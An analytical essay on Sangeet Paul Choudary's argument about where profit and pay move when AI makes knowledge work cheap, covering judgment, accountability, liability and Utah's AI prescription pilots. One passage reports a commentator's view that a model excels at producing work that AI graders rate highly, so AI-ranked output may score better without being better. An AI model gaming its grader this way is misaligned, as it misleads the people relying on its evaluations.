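# Sangeet Paul Choudary on where value moves when intelligence becomes abundant

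## The argument, and how it differs from accounts of automation

Sangeet Paul Choudary writes about business strategy and advises companies on it. He is best known for his work on platforms, businesses such as Airbnb and Uber that make money by matching buyers with sellers, and he co-wrote *Platform Revolution* with Marshall Van Alstyne and Geoff Parker. His book *Reshuffle: Who Wins When AI Restacks the Knowledge Economy* appeared in 2025. *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, a profile from Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, lists the publisher as "Independent". Choudary won the 2025 Thinkers50 Strategy Award, according to the list of winners in Thinkers50's *Distinguished achievement awards*. The award goes to a thinker, so the book could not have won it, though a review of *Reshuffle* on Yanjun Qi's website names the book as the winner and Crowdsourcing Week's *Reshuffle* page puts it on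 the final shortlist.

In the book, Choudary argues that when AI can do a large share of office work cheaply, profit and pay move to whatever is still scarce.

### From scarcity to a new constraint

Choudary's argument starts from a distinction, drawn in *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI* (2025), between intrinsic value, which is what a thing means to someone, and economic value, which is what people will give up to get it. Air keeps everyone alive but is free because it is plentiful, though a diver pays for it by the tank. A soldier's locket with a family photograph is priceless to the soldier but only scrap metal to a dealer. A thing earns money only if it is scarce and somebody else wants it. The labour economist David Autor (2024) applies the same reasoning to wages. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions to prevent collisions, yet in the United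 States in 2022 the median controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Controllers need years of training, and most of them could work as crossing guards without any more.

Choudary argues that AI greatly increases the supply of usable knowledge work, by which he means analysis, drafting or advice good enough to act on. In *Scarcity and strategy* (2026), he says he avoids the word "intelligence", which he considers a distraction unless it delivers usable work. Knowing whether a model reasons like a schoolchild or a doctoral student doesn't help a client much in estimating what a contract will cost to draft.

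As supply increases, the price of this work falls, which disrupts whatever people had built around the high price. Choudary sees a job as a bundle of tasks. Some need a specialist, while others stay in the bundle only because separating them would be more trouble than it is worth. Firms and products are bundles too. Record albums grouped a dozen songs together because shops sold discs. Downloads split albums into individual songs, and streaming services regrouped the songs into playlists. Choudary calls these two changes unbundling and rebundling. He concludes that value goes to whoever manages the new constraint, the factor that now limits what the rearranged system can deliver.

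On the banking podcast Breaking Banks, Choudary sorted constraints into scarcity, risk and coordination. Some jobs exist because a skill is rare, others because someone has to manage what might go wrong, and others because separate parties are hard to coordinate. According to the Manuscrypts blog's review, *Reshuffle* gives the examples of a ship's radio operator, an anaesthetist and a film producer. Choudary expects AI to remove much of the scarcity of skill, and he tells workers to look for risk and coordination.

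Choudary writes about five places where value might settle, and they fit this scheme fairly well. Judgment belongs under scarcity, because few people have a long record of good decisions. Accountability and trust belong under risk, and an auditor's legal right to sign off is the obvious example. Integration and control of workflows belong under coordination, where Choudary also expects AI to cut the cost of translating between firms' formats. Judgment fits least well, because he defines it as making the final call while bearing the consequences, and bearing the consequences belongs under risk.

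Choudary uses "scarcity" in two senses. The broad sense covers everything that earns money, including liability and coordination, because a firm can charge for bearing a risk only if few others are able or willing to bear it. The narrow sense is one of his three kinds of constraint and covers only rare expertise. He can therefore say that AI removes scarcity in the narrow sense and still advise a chief executive to follow the scarcity in the broad sense.

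### Who gets the saving

An invented example shows what the last step of the argument requires. A consultancy sells a report for 100. Research accounts for 70 of that, a qualified person's sign-off for 20, and fitting the report to the client for 10. AI then brings the research down to 2. If rival consultancies can all buy the same AI and find someone to sign, they will undercut one another until the report costs 2 + 20 + 10 = 32. The client keeps the other 68. The signer still gets 20, although sign-off is now the biggest item on the bill.

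Now suppose that only one party has the right to sign. The client was willing to pay 100 for the report and, if nothing else has changed, still is. With 2 going to the research and 10 to the fitting, the signer can charge up to 100 − 2 − 10 = 88. At that price, the signer gets the entire saving, which is again 68.

In most real cases, the price will fall between 32 and 100, depending on how many people can sign and whether the client could manage without a signature. At 32, more clients will want reports, and if sales double, signers as a group will earn 40 instead of 20. But they will be doing twice the work at the old rate, so a task can become the bottleneck without its pay rate rising.

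This counts against the strong form of the thesis. Qi's review sums up the book's view that the value once locked up in scarce expertise "doesn't disappear—it migrates". In the competitive version of the example, most of that value passes from producers to customers. A reader commenting on one of Choudary's posts made much the same objection, that when productivity rises quickly, people gain through lower prices even if their skills earn less.

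Choudary briefly supplies the missing condition in *The many fallacies of 'AI won't take your job, but someone using AI will'* (2025). He appeals to Ricardian rent, the income that goes to the owner of something in fixed supply, such as good farmland. He writes that value goes to whoever controls the scarcest complementary asset, which in this case is the signer who charges 88. His own example is clothing. Factories have become much more productive, but he says firms such as the fast-fashion company Shein have kept almost all of the gain because they decide what gets made. The passage gives no figures and leaves out shoppers, who presumably got some of the gain through cheaper clothes.

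### Tasks and systems

Choudary argues against what he calls task-centric thinking. Writers on automation usually list a job's tasks and ask whether a machine will do each one (automation) or help a person do it better (augmentation). The popular advice to start using AI before a colleague does is based on such a list. Choudary objects that people who give this advice assume everything around the job will stay the same.

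Choudary returns most often to the example of the shipping container. Before it, dockers handled loose cargo piece by piece. A standard box let cranes do the lifting, and many dock jobs disappeared. Choudary accepts this ordinary account of automation, but he sees a larger effect in what happened once ship, rail and lorry operators had all agreed to carry the same box. Transport became cheaper and, just as important to him, more reliable, so manufacturers no longer needed their suppliers close by and could buy parts from across the world. Singapore did well out of the change. Liverpool did badly, and its dockers had more to fear from trade leaving the port than from the cranes.

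The typist's job has almost disappeared, even though everybody now types. On a typewriter, a mistake or a late revision could mean retyping the document, so offices paid for people who typed fast and accurately. The word processor made corrections easy. Learning to use one did not save typists' jobs, because managers could now type badly themselves and fix the mistakes afterwards.

Defenders of task lists could reasonably reply that retyping a corrected page was a task the word processor automated, so a list detailed enough to include it would have marked typists as exposed to automation from the start. But the list would not have shown where the rest of the typing would go.

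The taxi driver keeps both the job and the task but loses bargaining power. In *AI won't eat your job, but it will eat your salary*, Choudary writes that drivers once had to learn to navigate for themselves, and that Google Maps then gave this skill to anyone with a phone. Uber put experienced drivers and amateurs into one pool and let software allocate the rides, and drivers lost the power to set a fare and much of their freedom to refuse a bad one. This case matters most for his forecast about pay, but it is also the least clear. Navigation skill lost its value at about the same time as a single company took control of matching drivers with riders, and Choudary does not try to separate the two effects or say what drivers earned before and after. The case is further complicated by licensing, because many cities had kept the number of taxis low by law and ride-hailing firms found a way around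 the cap.

In each of these cases the machine took over something that people could specify fairly exactly, such as lifting a box or finding a route. In The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy*, an interview from July 2026, Choudary said that earlier mechanisation mostly reached codified work, which someone can write down as a fixed procedure, while AI also reaches tacit work, which people do without being able to explain how. He gave the example of a market analysis, where nobody can list the steps in advance and the analyst works them out along the way, learning from what turns up. He said that Anthropic's model Claude now produces really good market analyses.

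If that is right, it weakens the task list, because the list assumes that the steps stay the same. It also changes who does the work. A client who can get the analysis from a model may stop asking a consultant for it. The consulting firm then has to find something else to sell, which is a bigger problem than having some of its tasks done faster. The claim also raises a difficulty for Choudary, because judgment is largely tacit, and a machine that can do tacit work may also be able to exercise judgment. He partly concedes this in *Humans as 'luxury goods'*. He writes that AI still struggles to capture certain kinds of knowledge, but adds "Never say never", because language models already approximate many forms of tacit knowledge that people once thought beyond any technology. He then names four kinds, including emotional knowledge, that he thinks remain human for now.

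### What economists already had

Economists who study automation would recognize much of this. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes a 2015 passage in which Autor argued that when machines make some steps in a process cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. Autor drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In that model, one failed step ruins the whole product, so the value of doing any step well depends on how well the others are done.

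The formal model closest to Choudary's argument is in Gans and Goldfarb's *O-Ring Automation* (2026). In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among tasks, and the quality of the finished product is the quality of every task multiplied together. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spreads the freed time over the remaining tasks and does them better.

A simple example with made-up numbers shows how strong the effect can be. A worker has twelve hours for four tasks. The quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the four qualities. Spending three hours on each task gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. If a machine then does one task at quality 3, no better than the worker did, the worker has four hours for each of the other three, and output rises to 3 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 192. Output more than doubles, entirely because the worker has more time for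 the tasks that weren't automated.

A firm therefore cannot judge whether to automate one task without looking at the others, and it may have to automate several at once even when machines improve smoothly. Labour income can rise under partial automation because the tasks the worker still does become the bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb also criticise exposure indices, the widely used scores that add up how many of an occupation's tasks a machine could do. These scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on one another. Gans and Goldfarb suggest that researchers study "the structure of bottlenecks" instead, which is nearly the same as Choudary's advice to look for the constraint.

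*Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) also offers a formal counterpart to rebundling. In its model, production is a sequence of steps that a firm groups into tasks and then into jobs. Dividing the work more finely allows more specialisation but requires more coordination. AI can run neighbouring steps as a single chain, so the benefit of automating a step depends on whether the steps on either side can join it. Demirer and colleagues explain that the returns arrive only once AI is good enough to make longer chains worthwhile. Because the way steps are grouped into jobs changes as AI improves, Choudary's charge that task-based thinkers treat jobs as fixed does not apply to this model.

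Economists have also asked when the tasks in a job stay bundled, a question Choudary says less about. Briefly's *AI threatens jobs that can be 'unbundled'* reports an argument by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu that a job stays whole when splitting it costs too much, for instance because one person must be liable for all of it. They argue that in such a job AI improves the work and the human keeps the job.

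The core mechanism is therefore not new, and parts of it have been stated more precisely elsewhere. Choudary mostly adds scope. The formal models deal with a worker or a firm, while his cases include ports, retailers and whole industries, and he also considers who can dictate terms to whom. His account is less precise because a story about Liverpool, unlike a formal model, doesn't specify the conditions under which its conclusion fails. Qi, who reviewed the book warmly, warns that readers who want "regression tables and controlled studies" will be frustrated.

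### Pay in the jobs that survive

Choudary's most testable forecast is about wages. In *AI won't eat your job*, he writes that for the great majority of jobs, AI will leave the job in place and take "a nice chunky bite out of your salary". He is referring to the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages. He allows that it could hold steady or even rise where AI lets a worker move on to more valuable tasks, but he thinks a fall is very likely. He argues that AI helps weaker workers more than strong ones, so employers can more easily swap one for the other. Using the tool also generates data that improves it, and in time AI agents may take over the planning that used to keep a human in charge. He offers session musicians as a precedent. Streaming led to more recording and so to more sessions, but he says, without citing figures, that the rates no longer justify the effort.

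This is in tension with the result that labour income can rise. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, workers gain because machines take over the tasks around a skill and leave more time for it, whereas in Choudary's account they lose because machines give the skill itself to competitors. An accountant might experience both effects in the same year, and we can't tell from either argument which will be stronger. Benzell and Myers (2026), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, give a reason to distrust early evidence. In many of the cases they model, better technology first narrows the gap between workers and later widens it. Benjamin Todd (2025), who reasons from bottlenecks much as Choudary does, expects average wages to rise before they fall.

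Employment data bear on the forecast only indirectly. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. Choudary is writing about people who keep their jobs but earn less, and a count of who has work would miss someone who lost a fifth of their salary. The gap doesn't show how pay changed, either. If firms stop hiring juniors, average pay in an occupation can rise simply because its lowest-paid workers are missing. One would also expect a 19% shortfall from plain automation of junior work, even if the workers who stay lose none of their premium.

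A better test would be whether the pay gap between experienced workers and novices in the same occupation is shrinking faster where AI is heavily used. Choudary explains the lack of visible change in *The many fallacies* by saying that most economic indicators "measure continuity, not commoditization". That is a fair point about head counts, but it is less convincing about wages, which governments and payroll companies record in detail and where a falling premium should eventually appear. In *How to reimagine your work in the age of AI* (2026), he announced a jobs index that would apply the *Reshuffle* thesis to market data and score how far particular jobs are changing. Because such an index assumes the thesis is true, it could rank occupations without showing whether their pay had dropped.

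## Judgment: the sommelier, the strategist and the television schedule

Although Choudary forecast lower pay, in 2025 he expected a small group of people to earn more because of AI. In *Humans as 'luxury goods' in the age of AI*, he used a bottle of wine to explain who they were. The bottle sells for $80 in shops and $400 in a restaurant, where a sommelier tells the table about the vineyard and the family that has run it for six generations. Diners could look up the label and the tasting notes on their phones, so Choudary concludes that they are paying for confidence in their choice and the pleasure of feeling like connoisseurs, rather than for information.

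### What the sommelier sells

He generalised this into a chain in which somebody thinks of a question (curiosity), gathers possible answers (knowledge), throws most of them out (curation) and makes the final decision (judgment). AI makes knowledge easy to get, and Choudary argued that value then moves to the steps before and after it.

His example of curiosity was the Wright brothers. Most people trying to build aeroplanes in the early 1900s wanted stronger engines. The Wrights asked how to keep a machine stable and under control, which they could study cheaply with gliders and a wind tunnel. He also anticipated the objection that recommendation algorithms already curate. He answered that an algorithm matches items to the tastes people have, while the curators who earn the most change those tastes.

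Choudary made his strongest claims about judgment. People trust someone's judgment, he wrote, because of a long record of hard-to-reverse decisions that put money or reputation at risk. Nobody can copy such a record or hand it to a colleague, so he called judgment "non-fungible" and said AI could not turn it into a commodity. He also thought few people had it, so he expected the labour market to split into a large tier of interchangeable consultants and a narrow band who sell themselves as luxury brands do. The economist Thorstein Veblen had observed that a higher price can increase demand for a status good, and Choudary expected something similar for the narrow band. They would have to prove their judgment by giving up or risking something of their own, for instance by investing their own money in the technology they recommend.

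The wine example supports only part of this argument. The extra $320 goes to the restaurant, and Choudary doesn't say how much of it reaches the sommelier. Restaurants without a sommelier also mark up their wine, because diners can't order from a shop instead. Choudary says that credentials such as those of the Court of Master Sommeliers created "artificial scarcity", so part of any premium may come from how few people hold them.

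In the same post, Choudary attacks what he calls the "human touch" fallacy, the belief that people are safe because customers will always prefer to deal with people. He agrees that human contact has great intrinsic value, but he thinks it earns nothing extra when plenty of people can offer it. He thinks AI can't really replace carers for the elderly and that ageing populations will need many more of them, yet he expects their pay to disappoint. Platforms will match carers with clients by location and star rating, as Uber already does with drivers, whose friendliness doesn't raise the fare. His prediction depends on clients accepting one carer in place of another. Passengers accept a different driver for each short ride, but the family of someone with dementia who needs to see the same face every morning might not accept a change of carer.

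### What streaming did to the schedule

By August 2026 Choudary had become much more doubtful about judgment. In *Scarcity and strategy* he starts from broadcast television, where a network had a handful of prime-time slots and far more shows than it could air. Its programmers were paid to decide which shows deserved a slot and to cancel the failures quickly. Choudary thinks the important change with Netflix was that shows no longer needed a slot, whereas most accounts say that it made content abundant.

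Without a schedule, a series no longer needed 15 million viewers on the same night. A smaller audience over a longer time was enough, so narrower genres and darker themes became worth making. Writers could tell one story across a whole season, because viewers no longer missed a week, and episodes did not have to fit 22 or 44 minutes around the advertisements. Networks had relied on proven stars partly because a failed show wasted a scarce slot. Platforms had room for more shows, so they could take chances on other actors. Creators also gained bargaining power. They had needed the network to reach an audience, but now several platforms bid against one another for writers and producers. Choudary says this advantage was temporary but doesn't say who gained when it ended.

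The television programmer's judgment lost importance because a platform could commission many shows and see which ones people finished. The comparison with AI is weaker when it comes to production costs. Streaming ended the scarcity of airtime, so adding a show to the Netflix catalogue costs very little, but a drama still costs millions to make, and somebody has to approve the budget before anyone has watched an episode. AI lowers the cost of producing the options, so experiments in office work could become cheaper than Choudary's example suggests.

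### Selection, experiment and framing

Choudary then turns to companies, where expert time was expensive, so managers had to decide which questions deserved serious analysis before they knew which would prove useful. If AI makes it cheap to draft and simulate many more options, he thinks value could move in three directions.

One shift is towards selection. When AI can write 100 plausible strategies instead of five, the person who can pick the right one should become more valuable. Choudary argued something close to this in 2025, but he now rejects it as "human exceptionalism". An AI that can generate strategies can also rank them, criticise them, compare them with the evidence and learn which recommendations worked. He compares firms that rely on human selection to the prompt engineers of 2024, who exploited an inefficiency that did not last.

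Experiments might also replace prediction. Suppose one product idea in ten is good. A novice picks ideas at random, while an experienced executive's picks are good three times in ten. If the company can afford to test only three ideas, the executive has a 66% chance of finding at least one good one (1 − 0.7³) and the novice has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³). If it can afford to test thirty, the executive is almost certain to find one, but the novice's chance rises to 96%. The executive's judgment is as good as before, but the company has much less reason to pay for it. Choudary likewise concludes that if the cost of experiments collapses, the value of judgment does too.

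But he adds that a company can't run a trial version of an acquisition or a reorganisation, and it can't easily undo damage to its reputation. With only one attempt, the executive in the example succeeds 30% of the time and the novice 10%, and cheap testing of other decisions doesn't narrow that gap.

The last possibility is that framing becomes scarce, because AI enlarges the pool of options faster than anyone can search it. As Choudary puts it, AI can produce thousands of answers to the wrong question for almost nothing. If weak ideas fill the pool and only one in 500 is good, the novice's thirty tests find a good one about 6% of the time. A company would then place a high value on someone who can say what problem it is trying to solve and which ideas belong in the pool.

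He concludes that the scarce asset is the "learning architecture" that joins these activities, rather than any one of them. By this he means an organisation's way of framing questions, generating options, testing them, deciding when to commit and using the results in the next round. The claim is hard to disagree with, but this is also its weakness, because one can credit any successful company with a good learning architecture afterwards, and Choudary gives no way of recognising one beforehand.

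Most of this version was already in the 2025 chain. Framing is what the chain called curiosity, discarding weak options is curation, and commitment is judgment. The new version adds a test against reality, with results that feed back into the next question. The Wright brothers fit this version better than the one they were meant to illustrate, because they framed the problem well and then tested cheap gliders, many of which crashed.

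Choudary no longer claims that judgment is a lasting human advantage which AI cannot turn into a commodity, though he doesn't mention the earlier post or say that he has changed his mind. He still values good questions, and he still sees a place for judgment wherever a decision can't be undone. In 2025 he thought the person who benefits was someone with a long record, but he now thinks it is an organisation, possibly a newcomer with little expertise in the industry. A company can also go on using a learning process after the people who designed it have left. This is a worse forecast for experienced workers, even those with excellent judgment.

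His objection to selection is only about choosing well. In 2025 judgment also meant being accountable for the choice, and an AI's ranking, however good, doesn't provide that accountability.

### Can AI choose well?

Researchers can measure whether AI ranks options as well as experts do. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave AI models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which was better. The correct answer was the one an experienced researcher had preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and none did clearly better than chance.

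This is only weak evidence against Choudary's objection. A model that can't tell a good proposal from a poor one can't take over selection, but 92 pairs are too few to show clearly whether a model can. Someone tossing a coin would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's 60% is at the edge of what luck could produce. Baig and colleagues plotted nineteen models, and if all nineteen had been guessing independently, there would be a roughly even chance that the best of them reached 60%. Fable 5 may have been doing more than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason. We can learn almost nothing from the scores below 50%.

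Baig and colleagues based the human figure on ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Before any discussion, their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores, agreement reached 68% on the judgments they felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which raises the estimate to 77%. That figure also needs care, because it excludes close calls and the experts had discussed the proposals, while the models worked alone. The experts' low initial agreement also raises doubts about Choudary's 2025 position that clients should pay a premium for judgment they can't measure.

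Some of the models' errors look fixable. Each proposal answered a question, and the models gave too much weight to how closely it did so, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. On the 74 pairs drawn from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%. Overweighting the question is the sort of temporary weakness Choudary has in mind. However, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models on general tests of AI agents, still scored near chance on TASTE.

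TASTE shows that in mid-2026 AI models were unreliable substitutes for a safety researcher's opinion of a written proposal. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which succeeded, so the study can't show whose opinion was right. Judgment in Choudary's full sense also requires having money or a career at stake in the choice, and nobody in the study did.

A larger study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four fields from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared them with what researchers in those fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as the human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI found the AI proposals weakest on expected chance of success. The proposals that matched no human paper got the worst ratings of all, which suggests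 that they weren't generally good ideas humans had missed. This complicates Choudary's case for framing, because the models found the right topics easily enough but struggled to decide exactly what to do about them.

AI does much better when a result can be scored. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in AI models, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents could propose a training method, try it and look at the score. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on. This supports the case for experiments over prediction, at least where a test is quick and people agree on what counts as success, neither of which is true when a board considers a merger.

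Using AI to select from AI's own work creates a further difficulty. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but with "very low wisdom", because it solves extremely hard problems and then misunderstands what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also finds it very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. That is one commentator's opinion of one model. If it holds more widely, a company that uses one AI to write strategies and another to rank them may get strategies that score better without being better, and it will need a person or a real-world test to notice. People still have to check ordinary work as well. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on tasks from the research group Epoch AI met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

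### Imas and the value of a human maker

The economist Alex Imas gives a different answer to Choudary's question about what stays scarce. In the April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas argues that as machine-made goods become cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on a human providing them. Imas calls this the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality as well as art and craft.

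The argument starts with farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs fewer than 2% now. Machines made food cheap, and people can eat only so much, so they spent the savings on other things and jobs moved to the industries that supplied them. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for most of the rest. Where jobs move therefore depends mostly on what people buy as they get richer. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the ratio was larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

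Imas also has experimental evidence that buyers care who made a thing. In an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints, some described as made by humans and others as made with AI. Being the only copy raised a human-made print's value by 44%, but an AI-made print's by only 21%. Buyers seemed to feel that an AI picture could always be reproduced, however few copies existed.

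Choudary could use this result himself, because the premium came from there being only one copy, and his sommelier also sells exclusivity. He and Imas disagree about whether ordinary human work is scarce. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Imas described humans as "naturally scarce", whereas Choudary argues in the case of carers that humans are plentiful and a platform can make them interchangeable. Imas could reasonably reply that no software lets a nurse spend the same hour with two different patients.

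Both could still be right, because Imas is mainly describing where spending and jobs go, while Choudary is describing what a worker can charge. If spending on care rises by half but the number of carers doubles as people who have lost office jobs move into it, the sector grows but income per carer falls by a quarter. Imas accepts that labour's share of the whole economy may shrink and thinks his argument works best in rich countries. Imas's essay opens with Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its coffee-making, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop. That is evidence that customers want a person behind the counter, but it doesn't show how much that person earns, which is Choudary's concern.

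In the long run, the outcome also depends on whether people's desire for machine-made goods can be satisfied. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* works through a case in which it can. If K is the quantity of machine-made goods, people's enjoyment of them is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ), which can never exceed 10, and one more unit is worth 10e⁻ᴷ. When K goes from 1 to 2, the value of an extra unit drops from about 3.7 to 1.4. If the price matches that value, total spending on machine-made goods falls from 3.7 to 2.7 even though people have twice as many, and a growing share of their money goes to human work. This result depends on the ceiling on enjoyment. If AI keeps inventing new kinds of goods that people want, the ceiling keeps rising, and spending may never shift to human workers such as baristas.

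## Accountability and trust: the auditor, the anaesthetist and the prescribing doctor

However well an AI chooses, nobody can sue it or take away its licence, so a person or a company has to answer for its output. Choudary's 2025 definition of judgment included this duty to bear the consequences, and people and companies may still be paid for taking it on even where they are no longer paid for choosing well.

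### The auditor and the copywriter

In The OSVerse interview, Choudary compared a copywriter with an audit or tax consultant. AI may take over most of the work in both jobs. A client can print an AI-written slogan without asking anyone, but a company that must publish audited accounts can't approve them itself, however good its software, because the law gives the auditor what Choudary calls the "right of final sign-off". He describes this as a structural constraint, a protected position that lets its holder keep value after the work becomes cheap.

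The copywriter also competes with other copywriters. According to *Worried AI is going to take your job?*, one reader's notes on *Reshuffle*, the book cites a Harvard Business School study in which AI help cut the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers from over 20% to 4%. If something similar happens with slogans, clients will have little reason to pay extra for the best writer. An auditor can still charge for a signature without being better than other auditors.

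But every licensed audit firm has the same right, so it keeps software companies out of the market without stopping auditors from undercutting one another. As with the consultancy report, if several firms bid for an audit, the client will get most of what AI saves. Only a handful of firms are large enough to audit a multinational, so they are better placed to keep those savings than a local accountant with dozens of rivals.

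*Reshuffle* uses the anaesthetist as its example of a job built around risk. The Manuscrypts blog's review of the book says the anaesthetist makes decisions as the patient responds and takes on the risk, which covers both preventing harm and answering for it afterwards. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a trained person has to act at once, while any compensation usually comes later, from a hospital or an insurer. An auditor handles no such emergencies, and more of the job's value depends on the legal right to sign. If the law stopped requiring either of them, hospitals would still want someone in the operating theatre, but some companies would probably drop the audit.

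### Who pays when the output is wrong

The same reviewer quotes the book's line, "Tools amplify performance but solutions absorb risk." A tool might help a lawyer draft a contract in an hour instead of a day, but the lawyer still has to deal with any faulty clause. Someone who sells a solution promises a contract that works and takes the loss if it doesn't.

In the notes, the reviewer also mentions the burger chain that the YouTube star MrBeast assembled from ready-made services for ordering, cooking and delivery. The reviewer attributes its failure to poor quality control and to nobody taking responsibility for the whole process.

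In a contract, absorbing risk means agreeing to pay when the output is wrong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a vendor charges each client $10,000 a year for AI that prepares tax filings, and each year one client in 100 suffers an error that costs $200,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, the vendor pays $10,000 of the loss and the client bears the other $190,000. Errors then cost the vendor an average of $100 per client each year.

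If the vendor agrees to cover the whole loss, errors cost it $2,000 per client, so it has to charge at least $1,900 more to be no worse off. Anything above that is its reward for taking on the risk. The vendor also gains more from accuracy, because halving the error rate now saves it $1,000 per client.

Few vendors of AI agents seem willing to make that promise. In March, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) wrote that vendors were still taking on "minimal risk" for what their agents produce. Another law firm, Loeb & Loeb (2026), pointed out that customers are used to having one supplier guarantee the whole product, but a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model doesn't fully control that product.

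This fits Choudary's view that risk remains a constraint after usable knowledge work becomes cheap. It is less encouraging for individual professionals, because covering a $200,000 loss takes capital, and insurers and large companies have far more than an accountant does. Once insurers have seen enough claims to estimate the error rate, they can compete to cover the losses, which would push the extra charge down towards $1,900. Professionals will still earn something if they can catch errors the software misses, but they will be paid for skill, which Choudary expects AI to make less scarce.

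### Trust without a trusted expert

Customers may want a reason to trust a provider as well as someone to sue, and the two can come from different sources. A person who books a stranger's flat on Airbnb relies on reviews from earlier guests. Good reviews make a bad stay less likely, but the guest still needs someone to pay for a suitcase ruined by a burst pipe. The Manuscrypts reviewer, summarising the book, writes that trust is "practically a 'system'" and gives the payments company Stripe and the carmaker Tesla as other examples.

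Airbnb's review system lets someone who has rented out a spare room for two years compete with a hotel that has spent decades building its name. This is hard to reconcile with Choudary's 2025 argument that clients trust an expert because of a long personal record that nobody can copy. Good reviews may let the host charge more, but the host can't easily take them to another site. Airbnb therefore keeps much of the value of the trust, even though guests wrote the reviews and hosts earned them.

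An expert's reputation should hold its value best where customers can't judge the result or compare it with others. A company may wait years to learn whether the tax advice it received was sound, for example, whereas guests in a rented flat know by the next morning whether it was clean.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Two pilots in Utah give some evidence of what happens to a professional's work when software makes the decision. In December 2025, the state let the start-up Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 190 common drugs (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of a service, starting at $4.99 a month, in which AI issues new prescriptions for acne (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

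Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that Nolla's app examines photographs of the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates a severity score. It refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor. For everyone else, it can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients put on their skin.

Physicians do less at each stage of the pilot. For the first 100 patients, they approve every prescription before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. These reviews happen daily, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). After the 500th patient, a physician checks a sample once a week.

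Physicians' early reviews help build trust in the AI, much as guests' reviews do for hosts on Airbnb. If physicians keep approving the AI's choices, those approvals become evidence that patients don't need a physician's review. Nolla says that clinicians agree with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, and Doctronic claimed a 99.2% match in Fortune (2026). But these are the companies' own figures, and they don't measure whether patients got better. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, noted that nobody planned an independent evaluation of Doctronic's system after its launch.

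The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), partly settles who is liable. It makes the company "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. Nolla's terms of service may not limit or disclaim its liability for "physical, medical, or legal harm" caused by the AI's outputs. Patients who suffer physical harm also keep any legal remedy that the contract doesn't expressly waive. Utah has therefore relaxed the rules on who may prescribe without letting the company disclaim liability for the AI's mistakes.

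Even with the contract, an injured patient would still have to show that Nolla was liable under ordinary law, and might not succeed. A physician who approved the prescription might share the blame. By the third stage, no physician will have looked at most patients' prescriptions, which makes Nolla the obvious party to sue.

Responsibility was less clear in the Doctronic pilot. Mello said the company's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm, yet it had malpractice insurance for its AI. Saag, a practising doctor, argued in *AI Prescribing Has Entered the Chat* that the company was in effect the "prescriber of record" and had taken on a doctor's usual liability. But PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* reported that regulators had said participating providers kept responsibility. Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with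 a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled the matter, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

Doctronic's review rules show how far paid human work can shrink while somebody remains accountable for every decision. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication and then a random 10% of the rest. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals in one category, physicians review 250 + 975 = 1,225, or about 12%, but a patient harmed by any of the other 8,775 will still want someone held accountable.

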